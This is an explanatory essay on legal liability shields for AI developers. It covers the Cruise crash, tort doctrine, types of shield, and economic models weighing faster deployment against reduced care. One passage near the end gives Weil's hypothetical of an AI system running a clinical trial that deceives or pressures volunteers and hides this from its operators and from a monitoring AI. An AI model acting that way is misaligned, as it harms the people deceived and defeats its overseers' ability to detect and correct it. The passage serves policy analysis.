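# Liability Safe Harbors for AI Deployment: What They Attract and What They Cost in Safety

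## What a liability safe harbor shields, and from whom

A liability safe harbor, or liability shield, is a legal rule that removes or limits someone's legal responsibility for harm, often on stated conditions. Governments have used such rules for decades to encourage firms to take on activities that carry a risk of lawsuits, such as vaccine production. Several governments now offer or propose them to companies that build and operate artificial intelligence. Some let a company test a self-driving car without a permit, and one proposal would protect the developer of a large AI model from lawsuits over mass deaths. Supporters expect shields to bring useful technology sooner and reveal its faults faster. Critics expect the protected companies to take less care and injured people to go uncompensated.

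People use the word "shield" for both regulatory relief and immunity from lawsuits. In regulatory relief, a regulator promises not to enforce a rule or collect a fine, but an injured person can still sue the company unless the terms also cover lawsuits. Most of the AI regimes that people describe as shields give only regulatory relief.

### One crash and its consequences

On the night of October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its detection system did not register that she was underneath, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

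California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) acted first, suspending Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial deployment 22 days after the crash. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists among the grounds that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a human safety driver.

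The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty on Cruise in September 2024. The penalty in NHTSA's *Consent Order* concerned crash reports, mainly the two Cruise filed one day and nine days after the collision. Neither mentioned the dragging, although Cruise had given the agency a full video the day it filed the first. Federal prosecutors then charged Cruise with providing a false record. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company accepted a $500,000 fine and a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends the charge for three years if Cruise keeps to the terms.

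Finally, the pedestrian had her own claim. Mathews (2024), in *GM-owned Cruise reached a more than $8M settlement with pedestrian*, reported a settlement of between $8 million and $12 million, citing a person with knowledge of the matter.

The two public payments total $2 million, at most a quarter of the settlement. Both went to the government as penalties for bad reporting, not bad driving. A rule sparing Cruise every fine would have left the settlement, its largest known payment, in place. The DMV could still have taken the cars off the road even if Cruise had been immune from the pedestrian's lawsuit.

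### The law that a shield displaces

The pedestrian's claim falls under tort law, which requires a person who wrongfully harms another to pay damages. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists its purposes as compensation, deterrence and punishment. Punishment comes mainly through punitive damages, which courts award for especially bad conduct. The dispute over AI shields is about compensation and deterrence, and a policy can achieve one without the other. A fine deters without compensating anyone, while a public fund compensates but deters only if someone later collects from the company at fault. Congress created such a fund for the swine flu vaccine in 1976. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation Shielding Businesses and Individuals from Tort Liability* (2020) explains that injured people had to seek payment from the United States instead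 of the manufacturer, and that the government could in some circumstances recover the money from the manufacturer.

The usual basis for a tort claim is negligence. The injured person must prove that the defendant owed her a duty, breached it, and thereby caused an injury that the law recognises. To prove causation, she must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them is direct enough that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the harm. In the Cruise crash, the company could blame the hit-and-run driver for the initial impact, but it had a much weaker defence for the dragging, which resulted from what its own car did after stopping. The case settled before a verdict on either point.

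Strict liability does not depend on whether the defendant was careful. Its best-known form is product liability, under which a person hurt by a defective product can recover from the commercial seller if she shows that the product was defective when sold and that the defect caused her injury. One reason courts give for the rule is that a business can usually bear or insure against the loss more easily than the person it injures. A car's inability to detect a person beneath it may well count as a defect. But the classic claim is against someone who sold a product, and Cruise sold rides and kept the cars.

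The same difficulty arises for AI models that customers reach over the internet, whose legal status as products is unsettled. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with risks from advanced AI, has drafted a model state law that would remove the difficulty for the most capable models by designating them as products and their developers as manufacturers.

Negligence law already applies to AI developers. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, customer or not, so a developer that carelessly releases a system may owe damages for the resulting physical harm or property damage. Economic and emotional injuries are harder to bring under that duty, but Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that courts should extend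 it to them when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. He also argues that courts should borrow the "malfunction doctrine" from product liability, which lets a plaintiff infer a defect from the way a product failed, without identifying the faulty part. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, found many obstacles to holding anyone liable for injuries caused by what a chatbot writes. They oppose broad immunity, whether it comes from a statute or from these obstacles in practice, and they are nearly as wary of broad liability.

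Immunity therefore matters most where a plaintiff would probably win without it, because it moves the whole loss onto her. Where she would probably lose anyway, it takes little from her and gives the developer little beyond certainty and lower legal fees.

### How shields differ

Four things distinguish one shield from another: the consequence it removes, the people it protects, the harms it covers and the conditions it sets.

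The European Union's AI Act is unusually explicit about which consequences its safe harbor removes. Article 57 requires every member state to have an AI regulatory sandbox running by August 2027. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which firms may test a product for a limited time, often with some rules waived. A firm that follows its agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith pays no administrative fines for breaches of the Act. It remains liable to third parties for any damage its experiment causes, and the authority can still halt the test. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports the complaint that this continuing liability may deter developers from joining. If the complaint is right, lawsuits worry developers more than fines do, and regulatory relief alone will attract few of them.

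The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* forbids certain uses of AI, such as systems that deliberately encourage self-harm, and sets penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot cure. It also creates a rebuttable presumption that the company used reasonable care, which means a court accepts this as true until the other side disproves it. *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act*, by the law firm Davis Polk, describes the act's affirmative defenses, which defeat a claim if the defendant proves them. One protects a company that discovers its own violation through testing. Another protects a company that substantially complies with a federal risk-management framework, but only if it also found the violation through an internal review, a condition Davis Polk leaves out. These defenses apply in an action for penalties,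 which only the state's attorney general can bring, so they don't protect a company when an injured person sues for negligence.

Following the rules does not generally protect a company from such a suit either. For vehicles, the U.S. Code's *Relationship to other laws* section provides that compliance with a federal safety standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", the law that judges have developed case by case. The same section bars states from setting different standards for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. So preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, can remove a state's rules without blocking its residents' lawsuits.

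Regulatory relief is more common than protection from lawsuits because an agency controls its own permits and penalties and can waive them. Barring injured people from suing generally takes a legislature, and in the United States usually a state legislature, since tort law is mostly state law. Congress can override state law, but only under a power the Constitution grants it.

A shield may also protect one party and leave the next in the chain open to suits. The RISE Act, a 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress, would make a developer immune from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a "learned" professional uses the product. Only the developer would be immune, so a doctor who relied on the bad output could still be sued. Congress passed a similar protection in 1998 for suppliers of raw materials for medical implants. Such a shield moves liability from the developer to the deployer (the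 business that puts a system to use) and then to the user. Whether this weakens precautions depends on who is best placed to prevent the error.

Other shields depend on the kind of harm, or on who did the harmful act. According to *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026), the White House's March 2026 policy framework recommends that states not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models. Gun makers in the United States already have this type of protection. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would instead cover only "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people through certain kinds of misuse or autonomous conduct by a model.

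The conditions attached to shields vary most. Some shields do not apply if the company was reckless or grossly negligent. Others require a published safety plan, or regular audits, as in the agreements that the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) authorises. A condition preserves a company's incentive to take care only to the extent that meeting it makes the product safer. If a company can qualify just by publishing a document, the shield affects its engineering budget much as an unconditional one would.

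The table sets out six common forms.

| Shield | What the company escapes | The injured person's lawsuit | Usual condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waived permit | The need for permission before testing, and so the threat of losing it | Unaffected | Obeying the laws that remain |
| Sandbox waiver | Fines or named rules, for a limited time | Unaffected, unless the waiver covers it | Following an agreed test plan under supervision |
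| Affirmative defense | Liability in the type of action the defense covers | Fails only if the defense covers private suits | Proof of stated facts, such as use of a recognised risk framework |
| Conditional immunity | All damages for the covered harms | Barred for those harms | Duties such as disclosure or an audit |
| Damages cap | Any damages above the limit | Goes ahead, but may not pay for the whole loss | A claim of the covered type |
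| Reporting immunity | Penalties that rest on the company's own incident report | Goes ahead, perhaps without the report as evidence | A prompt and truthful report |

Reporting immunity would not have helped Cruise, whose offence was omitting the most serious fact from its report. The immunity is meant to make full reporting the safer choice for companies in future incidents.

### Why a government would offer one

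A test fleet or a laboratory brings jobs and investment, and residents may get a useful service before people elsewhere do. The EU's sandboxes officially aim, among other things, to improve competitiveness, speed up access to the European market and give regulators better evidence. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) also lists safer products for consumers. It cites a World Bank warning, based on financial technology, that administrative burdens and limited resources can outweigh the benefits. The White House's unifying aim is American leadership in AI.

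Competition between neighbouring states matters because companies can move. In May 2024, with its driverless permits in California still suspended, Cruise announced that it would resume testing in Phoenix. Arizona had courted the industry since a 2015 governor's order, which appears in the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*. But Cruise restarted with human drivers behind the wheel, which its remaining California permit still allowed. A company's arrival in a permissive state is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that lighter rules drew it there.

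### Two rival predictions

In 2020, Congress was considering whether to shield businesses from lawsuits over Covid-19. The Congressional Research Service wrote in an overview that lower exposure to lawsuits can encourage risky activities that benefit society, but can also leave injured people without compensation and weaken the deterrent to carelessness.

Supporters of AI shields also argue that shields help companies learn. A shield brings deployment that would otherwise come later or not at all, real-world operation reveals faults that testing missed, the company corrects them, and others learn from the correction. The argument depends on every one of these steps. The San Francisco crash did expose a fault, which was that the car could not detect a person beneath it, but Cruise's first two written reports to the federal regulator omitted the movement that revealed it.

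The opposing prediction rests on moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss. It too can fail if other pressures keep a company careful. In the six months after the crash, Mathews reported, General Motors cut Cruise's annual budget by $1 billion and replaced nearly all of its managers. The fines and settlement together came to at most $14 million. But General Motors made the cut after Cruise had lost its California permits and pulled its cars off the road nationwide, so it is weak evidence of how careful a company would be if no regulator could stop it.

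Both predictions can be true of the same shield, because it might bring more driverless cars to a city and also make each of them a little more dangerous. Counting the companies that arrive therefore doesn't show how the shield affects safety. That requires knowing the number of accidents per mile driven and, ideally, comparing it with the same company's record in a place where it had no shield.

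## The case for shields: uncertain liability delays useful technology

Supporters of shields argue that liability law encourages companies to delay useful technology because people harmed by the delay cannot sue. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car can sue the company that runs it, but if a drunk driver hits her in a city where driverless cars arrived ten years late, she cannot sue anyone over the delay. A company therefore pays for the crashes it causes, but not for those it could have prevented by launching sooner. Uncertainty about how judges and juries will treat a new kind of accident makes waiting even more attractive.

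The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies, applies this reasoning to general-purpose models. In *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime*, the firm warns that if plaintiffs keep winning suits against developers over other people's misuse of their models, this could leave only the richest developers in the market and lead newcomers to cut features and restrict who may use their products. According to Weil (2025), who rebuts him in *The Case for AI Liability*, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law thinks it is premature to rely on existing tort law while norms for AI are still forming, and expects a patchwork of state liability rules to hurt small developers most.

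History seems to offer some support for shields. *How Should AI Liability Work*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, lists technologies that developed with limited exposure to lawsuits: Covid vaccines, SpaceX's rocket launches, mobile phone towers, the internet and, above all, software. But this is a list of successes, and it leaves out technologies that spread without a shield, such as the motor car. Studies that compare an industry before and after a change in its liability are better evidence.

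Some people who share this outlook want only regulatory relief. Norman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Thrive in Arizona's Free-Market Fast Lane*, praises Arizona for "permissionless innovation", the principle that companies may try a new technology unless someone shows why they should not. Yet the Arizona rules he presents as a model still require driverless cars to carry insurance, which would make little sense if nobody could sue their operators.

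### How court errors keep safe firms out

Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, argue that some machine-learning systems cause harm that nobody could have foreseen in the sense negligence law requires. Because no one can predict how courts will handle such cases, investors cannot calculate the risk. They propose a guarantee scheme rather than immunity for developers. The industry would fund the scheme at least in part, and it would compensate people whose lawsuits are unlikely to succeed.

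Uncertainty alone does not justify a shield, because a rule that made developers pay for every injury would also be predictable. The case for immunity also requires the premise that the activity is worth more to society than to the firm that carries it out. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer 2013) builds its argument on that premise.

In the model, a firm decides whether to start an activity, such as selling a drug or building a nuclear plant, and whether to pay for a precaution. A firm is safe if the precaution would not lower its accident risk, and unsafe if the precaution would prevent more harm than it costs. After an accident, a court can see whether the firm took the precaution, but it sometimes misjudges whether the firm needed to.

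Lawsuits make an unsafe firm take a precaution only if skipping it costs the firm at least as much. If *c* is the cost of the precaution, *p* the chance of an accident without it, and *q* the chance that a court wrongly excuses the firm, damages must be at least *c* / [*p*(1 − *q*)]. Safe firms risk paying the same damages, because courts will sometimes wrongly blame them for skipping a precaution that would have done nothing. The more often courts excuse unsafe firms, the higher damages must be and the more a mistaken verdict costs a safe firm, so some safe firms never start operating.

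Schwartzstein and Shleifer show that if firms captured the whole value of their activity, strict liability with damages equal to the harm would produce both the right precautions and the right amount of activity, however badly courts judged who needed to be careful. The case for a shield therefore depends on a gap between social and private value. A new drug, for example, may be worth far more to patients than its maker earns from it. Jobs can create a gap too. Economists estimate that raising a dollar of tax costs the economy about 25 cents on top of the dollar, so a firm that replaces $20,000 of someone's welfare benefits with wages creates a $5,000 gain that it does not receive. A state that tries to attract AI companies for their jobs is relying on this kind of benefit.

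A regulator can help by examining firms before they start, telling some that they need the precaution and clearing the rest. Courts then take its finding into account. How far a cleared firm's liability should fall depends on how the social value of the activity, *b*, compares with the expected harm from an unsafe firm that takes no precaution, *p* × *h*, where *p* is the firm's probability of an accident and *h* is the harm an accident causes. If *b* is at least *p* × *h*, the best rule is complete immunity for cleared firms, because the activity's value at least covers the expected harm even when the regulator clears an unsafe firm by mistake. If *b* is smaller, cleared firms should pay lower damages but remain open to lawsuits.

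This test is hard to pass. Schwartzstein and Shleifer think that some vaccines and some treatments for the terminally ill might meet it. They say that aircraft maintenance does not, and that immunity would probably be inefficient for products such as automobiles. They conclude that preemption of lawsuits should be "quite rare". The U.S. Supreme Court has instead distinguished between types of product. It held in 2008 that federal approval of a medical device blocks injury suits, and in 2009 that approval of a drug does not.

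The model also assumes a competent regulator. If regulators err as often as courts, regulation alone does no better than lawsuits alone. A regulator of driverless cars or large AI models may know more engineering than a jury, but it needs a reliable way to tell a safe system from an unsafe one before release. Schwartzstein and Shleifer also rule out subsidies, though they doubt that allowing costly ones would change their results much. Even so, a state that can pay a company to come can encourage useful activity without weakening injured people's legal claims.

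### Harms that come to light only in use

Court errors matter more when nobody knows in advance which technologies are dangerous, as is often the case with AI. Economists disagree about whether this uncertainty is a reason to delay adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that society should adopt a risky technology gradually while it learns about the dangers. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that this finding depends on their assumption that knowledge of harms arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. He calls this "lab learning" and asks what changes if people discover harms only through use.

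His model has two periods and a planner who chooses how widely society adopts AI in each, from not at all (0) to fully (1). Full adoption brings a benefit *b* per period. If AI is harmful, it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The planner initially believes AI is harmful with probability μ. If it is, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the rate of adoption, so half adoption gives a 50 percent chance.

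Suppose first that the planner can withdraw AI after bad news. Full adoption then yields *b* − μ*d* on average in the first period. In the second, it yields *b* if AI proved harmless, which has probability 1 − μ, and nothing if the planner withdrew it. With δ as the weight on the second period, the expected total is

*b* − μ*d* + δ(1 − μ)*b*.

This is positive whenever μ is below (1 + δ)*b* / (*d* + δ*b*). (Gans's January 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but his payoff gives a plus.) Suppose the damage is four times the benefit and δ is 0.9. A planner who could learn nothing should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent, while one who learns from use should adopt it even when the chance is as high as 39 percent, accepting an expected loss now in return for the information.

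If society cannot reverse adoption, full adoption still reveals the harm, but the planner then has to live with it. With the same numbers, immediate full adoption is now best only if the chance of harm is below about 15 percent. Above that, the planner should adopt partially or not at all. In this case, learning through use makes an optimistic planner more cautious, although it can still justify a small-scale start for a mildly pessimistic one. Learning in the lab is never a reason to speed up, since the planner can get the same information by waiting.

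Laboratory tests can identify a technology's harms before release when laboratory conditions resemble those outside, as they often do for drugs and building materials. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without releasing a product.

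Gans models a planner who sets the amount of adoption and stops it after noticing harm, and leaves out companies, courts and lawsuits. The argument therefore supports letting companies start without proving safety in advance, but only if someone has the information and authority to stop them later. A shield that took away a regulator's power to suspend a permit would remove the step that makes early adoption worthwhile. Supporters can also cite Gans's point that what one country learns helps others, so each country has too little reason to go first, and some public inducement to host early trials may be justified.

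### Waiting for a nearly perfect car

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND estimated the harm from delaying driverless cars. They compared allowing sales once the cars were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer.

Kalra and Groves (2017) document their model in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*. The user supplies assumptions about how quickly driverless cars will spread and improve, which the model does not predict. The user also supplies assumptions about traffic growth, the safety of ordinary cars, how driverless cars affect the amount people travel, and whether older driverless cars can be upgraded. The model then calculates annual deaths with and without driverless cars.

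RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined. In one, cars that are 10 percent safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They become about 90 percent safer by 2035, account for 80 percent of miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, and the cars account for 80 percent of miles after 30 years. But they save 580,000 lives by 2070, about 520,000 fewer than in the first scenario.

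Kalra and Groves found that introducing self-driving cars early saved more lives over the long term in every scenario, and over the short term in most. Waiting could at best save roughly as many lives, and only if the cars improved quickly without wide deployment, which they considered implausible. Groves told Medical Xpress, in *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (2017), that nearly perfect cars "may be extremely difficult to achieve without widespread deployment".

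The cars in these scenarios are already safer than human drivers when they go on sale, so on average they save lives from the first year, even if they never improve. Learning adds to this benefit but may not account for most of it. In the two scenarios above, early release makes the cars available twenty years sooner, but makes them near-perfect only about five years sooner. *The Enemy of Good* therefore strongly supports releasing cars that are modestly safer than human drivers, but it does not support releasing cars that are less safe in the hope that they will improve.

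It also creates a practical problem for a regulator, because someone has to show that a car is 10 percent safer. "No one yet knows how we will demonstrate that level of safety," Kalra said in Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says*. Schwartzstein and Shleifer's regulator, who sorts firms before they start, would need to be able to demonstrate it.

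Kalra did not recommend releasing autonomous vehicles at the earliest moment. She put the right threshold somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect, and warned that public anger over one crash could halt the industry and so lead to more deaths than a cautious start. The Cruise crash later had a similar effect on one company. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, an autonomous vehicle company, and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

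*The Enemy of Good* is about how safe a car must be before regulators allow its sale. Kalra and Groves did not estimate how many companies would launch sooner if injured people could not sue. Anyone using their figures to argue for immunity would have to show that lawsuits, rather than permits or unfinished engineering, are keeping the cars off the road.

### When a bad start pays for itself

A new system that is worse than people at first can still be better overall if it improves fast enough. The following example uses invented numbers to show how long that might take and how much the result depends on the company's care.

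Human drivers have 1 crash per million miles. A driverless fleet that has covered *M* million miles has 1.5 × *M*^(−0.3) crashes per million miles. The count starts at *M* = 1 because the formula gives unrealistically high rates close to zero. Each doubling of the fleet's mileage cuts its crash rate by about 19 percent.

1. The fleet matches human drivers when 1.5 × *M*^(−0.3) = 1. That gives *M* = 1.5^(1/0.3) ≈ 3.9, or nearly 4 million miles.
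2. Its total crashes between 1 and *M* are the area under the curve, (1.5 / 0.7) × (*M*^0.7 − 1). Human drivers would have had *M* − 1 crashes over the same distance.
3. The totals are equal when 2.143 × (*M*^0.7 − 1) = *M* − 1. The solution is *M* ≈ 8.2, where both sides are about 7.2. By then the fleet has repaid its early excess.

Now suppose that a shield makes the company less careful, so its starting rate rises by a quarter, from 1.5 to 1.875, but it learns at the same pace. Putting 1.875 into the same equations gives the right-hand column.

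| | Careful company | Less careful company |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate, per million miles | 1.5 | 1.875 |
| Matches human drivers at | 3.9 million miles | 8.1 million miles |
| Largest excess over human drivers | 0.5 crashes | 1.8 crashes |
| Has repaid the excess at | 8.2 million miles | 20.5 million miles |
| Total crashes by 100 million miles (human drivers: 99) | 52 | 65 |

A 25 percent worse start makes repayment take two and a half times as many miles. For an early fleet that can mean years. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, has operated in Arizona since 2016, and by Norman's account its passengers had ridden a little over 20 million miles around Phoenix by September 2024. (Waymo's cars are not the fleet in the example: the company reports fewer crashes than human drivers have.)

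The last row shows the main dispute about shields, which is whether the fleet would have come without one. If it would not have, even the less careful company prevents 34 crashes over 100 million miles. If it would have come anyway, the shield has caused 13 crashes over the same distance.

The example favors early deployment in some ways. It treats all crashes as equally bad, and it assumes that each driverless mile replaces a human one and that improvement continues without a setback. It also adds up crashes across a whole city, although the later miles protect different people from those hurt in the first 4 million, so the crashes avoided later do not compensate the people already hurt.

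### Harm that cannot be undone

Early deployment is worth its risks only if people can act on what they learn. Driverless taxis meet this condition fairly well. Although deaths can't be undone, regulators can stop a deployment, as California did when it suspended Cruise, and a company can correct the same fault across its whole fleet.

Other uses of AI are harder to reverse. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, it cannot recall the copies others have downloaded. Schools and employers that reorganise their work around a tool may find it hard to return to the old way. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an article for general readers, Gans writes that AI's unintended consequences are likely to be difficult to reverse, and he does not claim that AI generally meets his more favourable condition. He recommends small-scale experiments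 while it is still possible to limit the damage, which is an argument against both a pause and rapid release to everyone.

The argument is weakest for catastrophes. Engineers improve a fleet by learning from many small failures, each of which does tolerable harm. A company can't learn this way from the mass-casualty events that the Illinois bill covers, and its record may look perfect until the first one.

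### Learning without the public road

The benefit of early release also shrinks if companies could learn the same things in other ways. Driverless car companies already run millions of simulated trips and test on closed tracks. They can also drive on public roads with a trained person behind the wheel, as Cruise did when it returned to the road in Phoenix. Only the lessons that companies would miss, or learn much later, using these methods count in favour of driverless release.

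Cruise's crash shows why it is hard to judge how much companies can learn only on public roads. Its engineers could have reproduced the fault on a closed track, with a dummy under a stopped car. But they would have had to think of that test first, and few engineers would begin with a pedestrian whom another driver has just thrown into the car's path. Supporters of early deployment expect public roads to produce many such combinations, and they are probably right about rare events. But a company has little excuse for using traffic to learn about common ones, such as a child stepping out between parked cars.

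Safety drivers offer a compromise, since the system drives on real streets while a person stands ready to intervene. RAND objected in 2017 that small fleets with safety drivers accumulate miles slowly. For many faults, then, supervised testing yields the same knowledge more slowly, and the case for going driverless rests on the value of the time saved. If the company in the invented example could complete the equivalent of its first 4 million miles in simulation and supervised driving, it would avoid the whole early excess of half a crash. The less careful company would need the equivalent of 8 million.

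## The case for full liability: developers take care when they pay for harm

The invented example assumed that one company was less careful. People who want developers to pay for all the harm they cause expect a liability shield to make companies less careful, because a company buys a precaution only if the precaution saves it more than it costs.

The economist Steven Shavell gave this idea its standard form in the 1980s. A company spends *x* on care. The chance of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as the spending rises. An accident would do harm *H*, and the company expects to pay a share *s* of that harm in damages. It chooses *x* to make this total as small as possible:

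*x* + *s* · *p*(*x*) · *H*.

The cost to society is *x* + *p*(*x*) · *H*, because someone bears the whole harm even if the company doesn't. The company's cost equals this when *s* is 1. When *s* is smaller, the company spends too little on care. If it pays 40 percent of the harm, an extra dollar of care must prevent more than $2.50 of expected harm for the company to gain.

### What a developer will spend on care

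Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a fault in an AI system will do $10 million of harm. A $50,000 precaution would cut the chance to 1 percent, and a further $30,000 would cut it to 0.5 percent.

| Precautions bought | Spending on care | Expected harm | Company's total cost if it pays all damages | Company's total cost if it pays 40 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $80,000 |
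| The first | $50,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 | $90,000 |
| Both | $80,000 | $50,000 | $130,000 | $100,000 |

A company buys both precautions if it must pay for all the harm it causes, but neither if it pays for only 40 percent. The lower share saves the company $50,000 and leaves other people with $120,000 in expected uncompensated losses.

Not every reduction in liability has this effect. Here the company keeps both precautions as long as it pays for more than 60 percent of the harm, so a damages cap that left it paying for 70 percent would not reduce safety. But when a company can adjust its care in small steps, such as hours of testing, any cut in the share of harm it pays for will reduce its care a little.

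The table assumes strict liability. Under negligence, a company owes nothing if it buys both precautions and the court considers them sufficient, so it will buy them whenever it expects to pay for more than 40 percent of the harm it would otherwise do. Negligence can therefore give companies a stronger reason to take care than strict liability does when many victims recover nothing. But the court has to know that the second precaution existed and was worth its price, which is hard when the technology is new.

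### Why companies pay for only part of the harm

Even without a liability shield, developers rarely pay for all the harm they cause. Some people never learn that an AI system hurt them, or lose too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Others sue but cannot prove what went wrong inside the model. If 70 percent of losses led to a claim and 60 percent of claims succeeded in full, the company would pay for 42 percent of the harm. Under strict liability, it would then buy neither precaution. Immunity would not make the company any less careful in that case, but the people it injured would lose compensation for that 42 percent.

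Some harms are too diffuse for a lawsuit. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of a developer that publishes details of its model, which helps slower rivals catch up. The leading companies then hurry and take less care. No court would make that developer pay for an accident that followed, even if its publication contributed.

A company may also be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes. A start-up with $4 million and no insurance can lose at most $4 million over a $10 million accident, so it too behaves as if it paid 40 percent. Even a developer worth $100 billion could pay only a tenth of the damages for a $1 trillion catastrophe. Bankruptcy already partly shields every developer from liability for the largest harms.

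Courts can correct for victims who do not sue by raising the damages for those who do. If only 40 percent of the harm leads to payment, multiplying each award by 2.5 restores the incentive to take care, and economists have long defended punitive damages on this ground. This does not work against a company that cannot pay even the original award.

### Testing first, damages afterwards

Compulsory testing can achieve some of what damages cannot. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a developer who decides how novel an algorithm to build. A more novel algorithm is more useful, but its harm to the public is harder to predict. The developer can release it to everyone at once or test it first on a small group, which in the model reveals the harm exactly. The developer suffers the same harm as one household and ignores the harm to the other *N* households.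 Without regulation, the developer keeps selling the algorithm until the harm is *N* + 1 times the level at which society would want it withdrawn.

A regulator who requires a test and blocks harmful algorithms solves only part of this problem. The developer still aims for too much novelty, because it benefits when a gamble succeeds and bears little of the harm that the regulator's limit allows. Unlimited liability would correct all of its decisions, but a developer that can't pay more than its revenue gambles too often. If it releases an untested algorithm, it keeps the profit when the algorithm turns out to be harmless and loses no more than its sales when the algorithm is disastrous.

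Testing shows the developer how much harm its product would cause, so it no longer has to gamble. If the damages would be less than its revenue, it would pay them in full and therefore takes proper account of them. If they would use up all its revenue, it has nothing to gain from selling and withdraws the product. Guerreiro and colleagues concluded that compulsory testing combined with liability comes close to the best possible result even when the developer's liability is capped. The drawback is that testing delays algorithms that were safe enough to release immediately.

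Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) have since changed their main conclusion. The May 2026 version of their paper allows developers to be more optimistic than the rest of society, and testing now leaves some doubt about the harm. A developer who thinks an accident is unlikely expects to pay little, even if the damages would be large. In the table above, a company that would pay for every dollar of harm, but believes accidents are only 40 percent as likely as they really are, takes neither precaution. A tax on expected harm could correct for this if the regulator knew what each developer believed. But the tax would have to be higher for optimists, so developers would pretend to be more pessimistic than they are.

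Under the revised proposal, a regulator first decides whether a system needs a limited trial, and with how many users, and then uses the results to allow wide release or order the system's withdrawal. Guerreiro and colleagues still expect damages to work well when developers know much more than regulators, both groups roughly agree about the danger, and courts can enforce the awards. Developers probably do know more about frontier models, but even the field's founders disagree about the danger. The paper contrasts Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the threat from AI, with Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears are overblown.

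In the first version, approval alone failed because the developer designed something too risky. The 2026 revision does not overturn that part of the argument, because its model starts with an algorithm that the developer has already designed. A regulator who controls release still needs some way to influence what companies build, and damages are one. Neither version supports immunity for a developer who can skip the test.

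### Charging for the catastrophe that did not happen

Courts cannot collect damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or disables the legal system. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Gabriel Weil (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes that courts make developers pay for that risk earlier, through the damages awarded when a system fails in a smaller way that could easily have been much worse.

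He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, and deceives or pressures people into taking part. It hides this from its operators and from the AI system monitoring it. The drug injures 100 people, who lose $100,000 each, or $10 million in all. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 plaintiffs receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

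The example leaves out how often such a failure would be discovered. If only one in ten equally risky deployments ended in a lawsuit like this, developers would expect to pay $200 million for each $2 billion risk. The award would have to be $20 billion to match the risk, and an award that large could bring back the judgment-proof problem, because some developers would be unable to pay it.

Weil pairs punitive damages with strict liability. Negligence requires a company only to follow established safety practices, but nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe. A developer that pays for all its accidents has a reason to invent better practices. He also thinks strict liability is easier for courts, because they would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a technical field. One objection is that AI benefits people who do not pay for it, which is the premise of Schwartzstein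 and Shleifer's case for immunity. Weil answers that grants, tax credits and prizes can reward those benefits directly. Exempting developers from paying for accidents is a poorly targeted subsidy, because it gives the most to the companies that impose the most risk.

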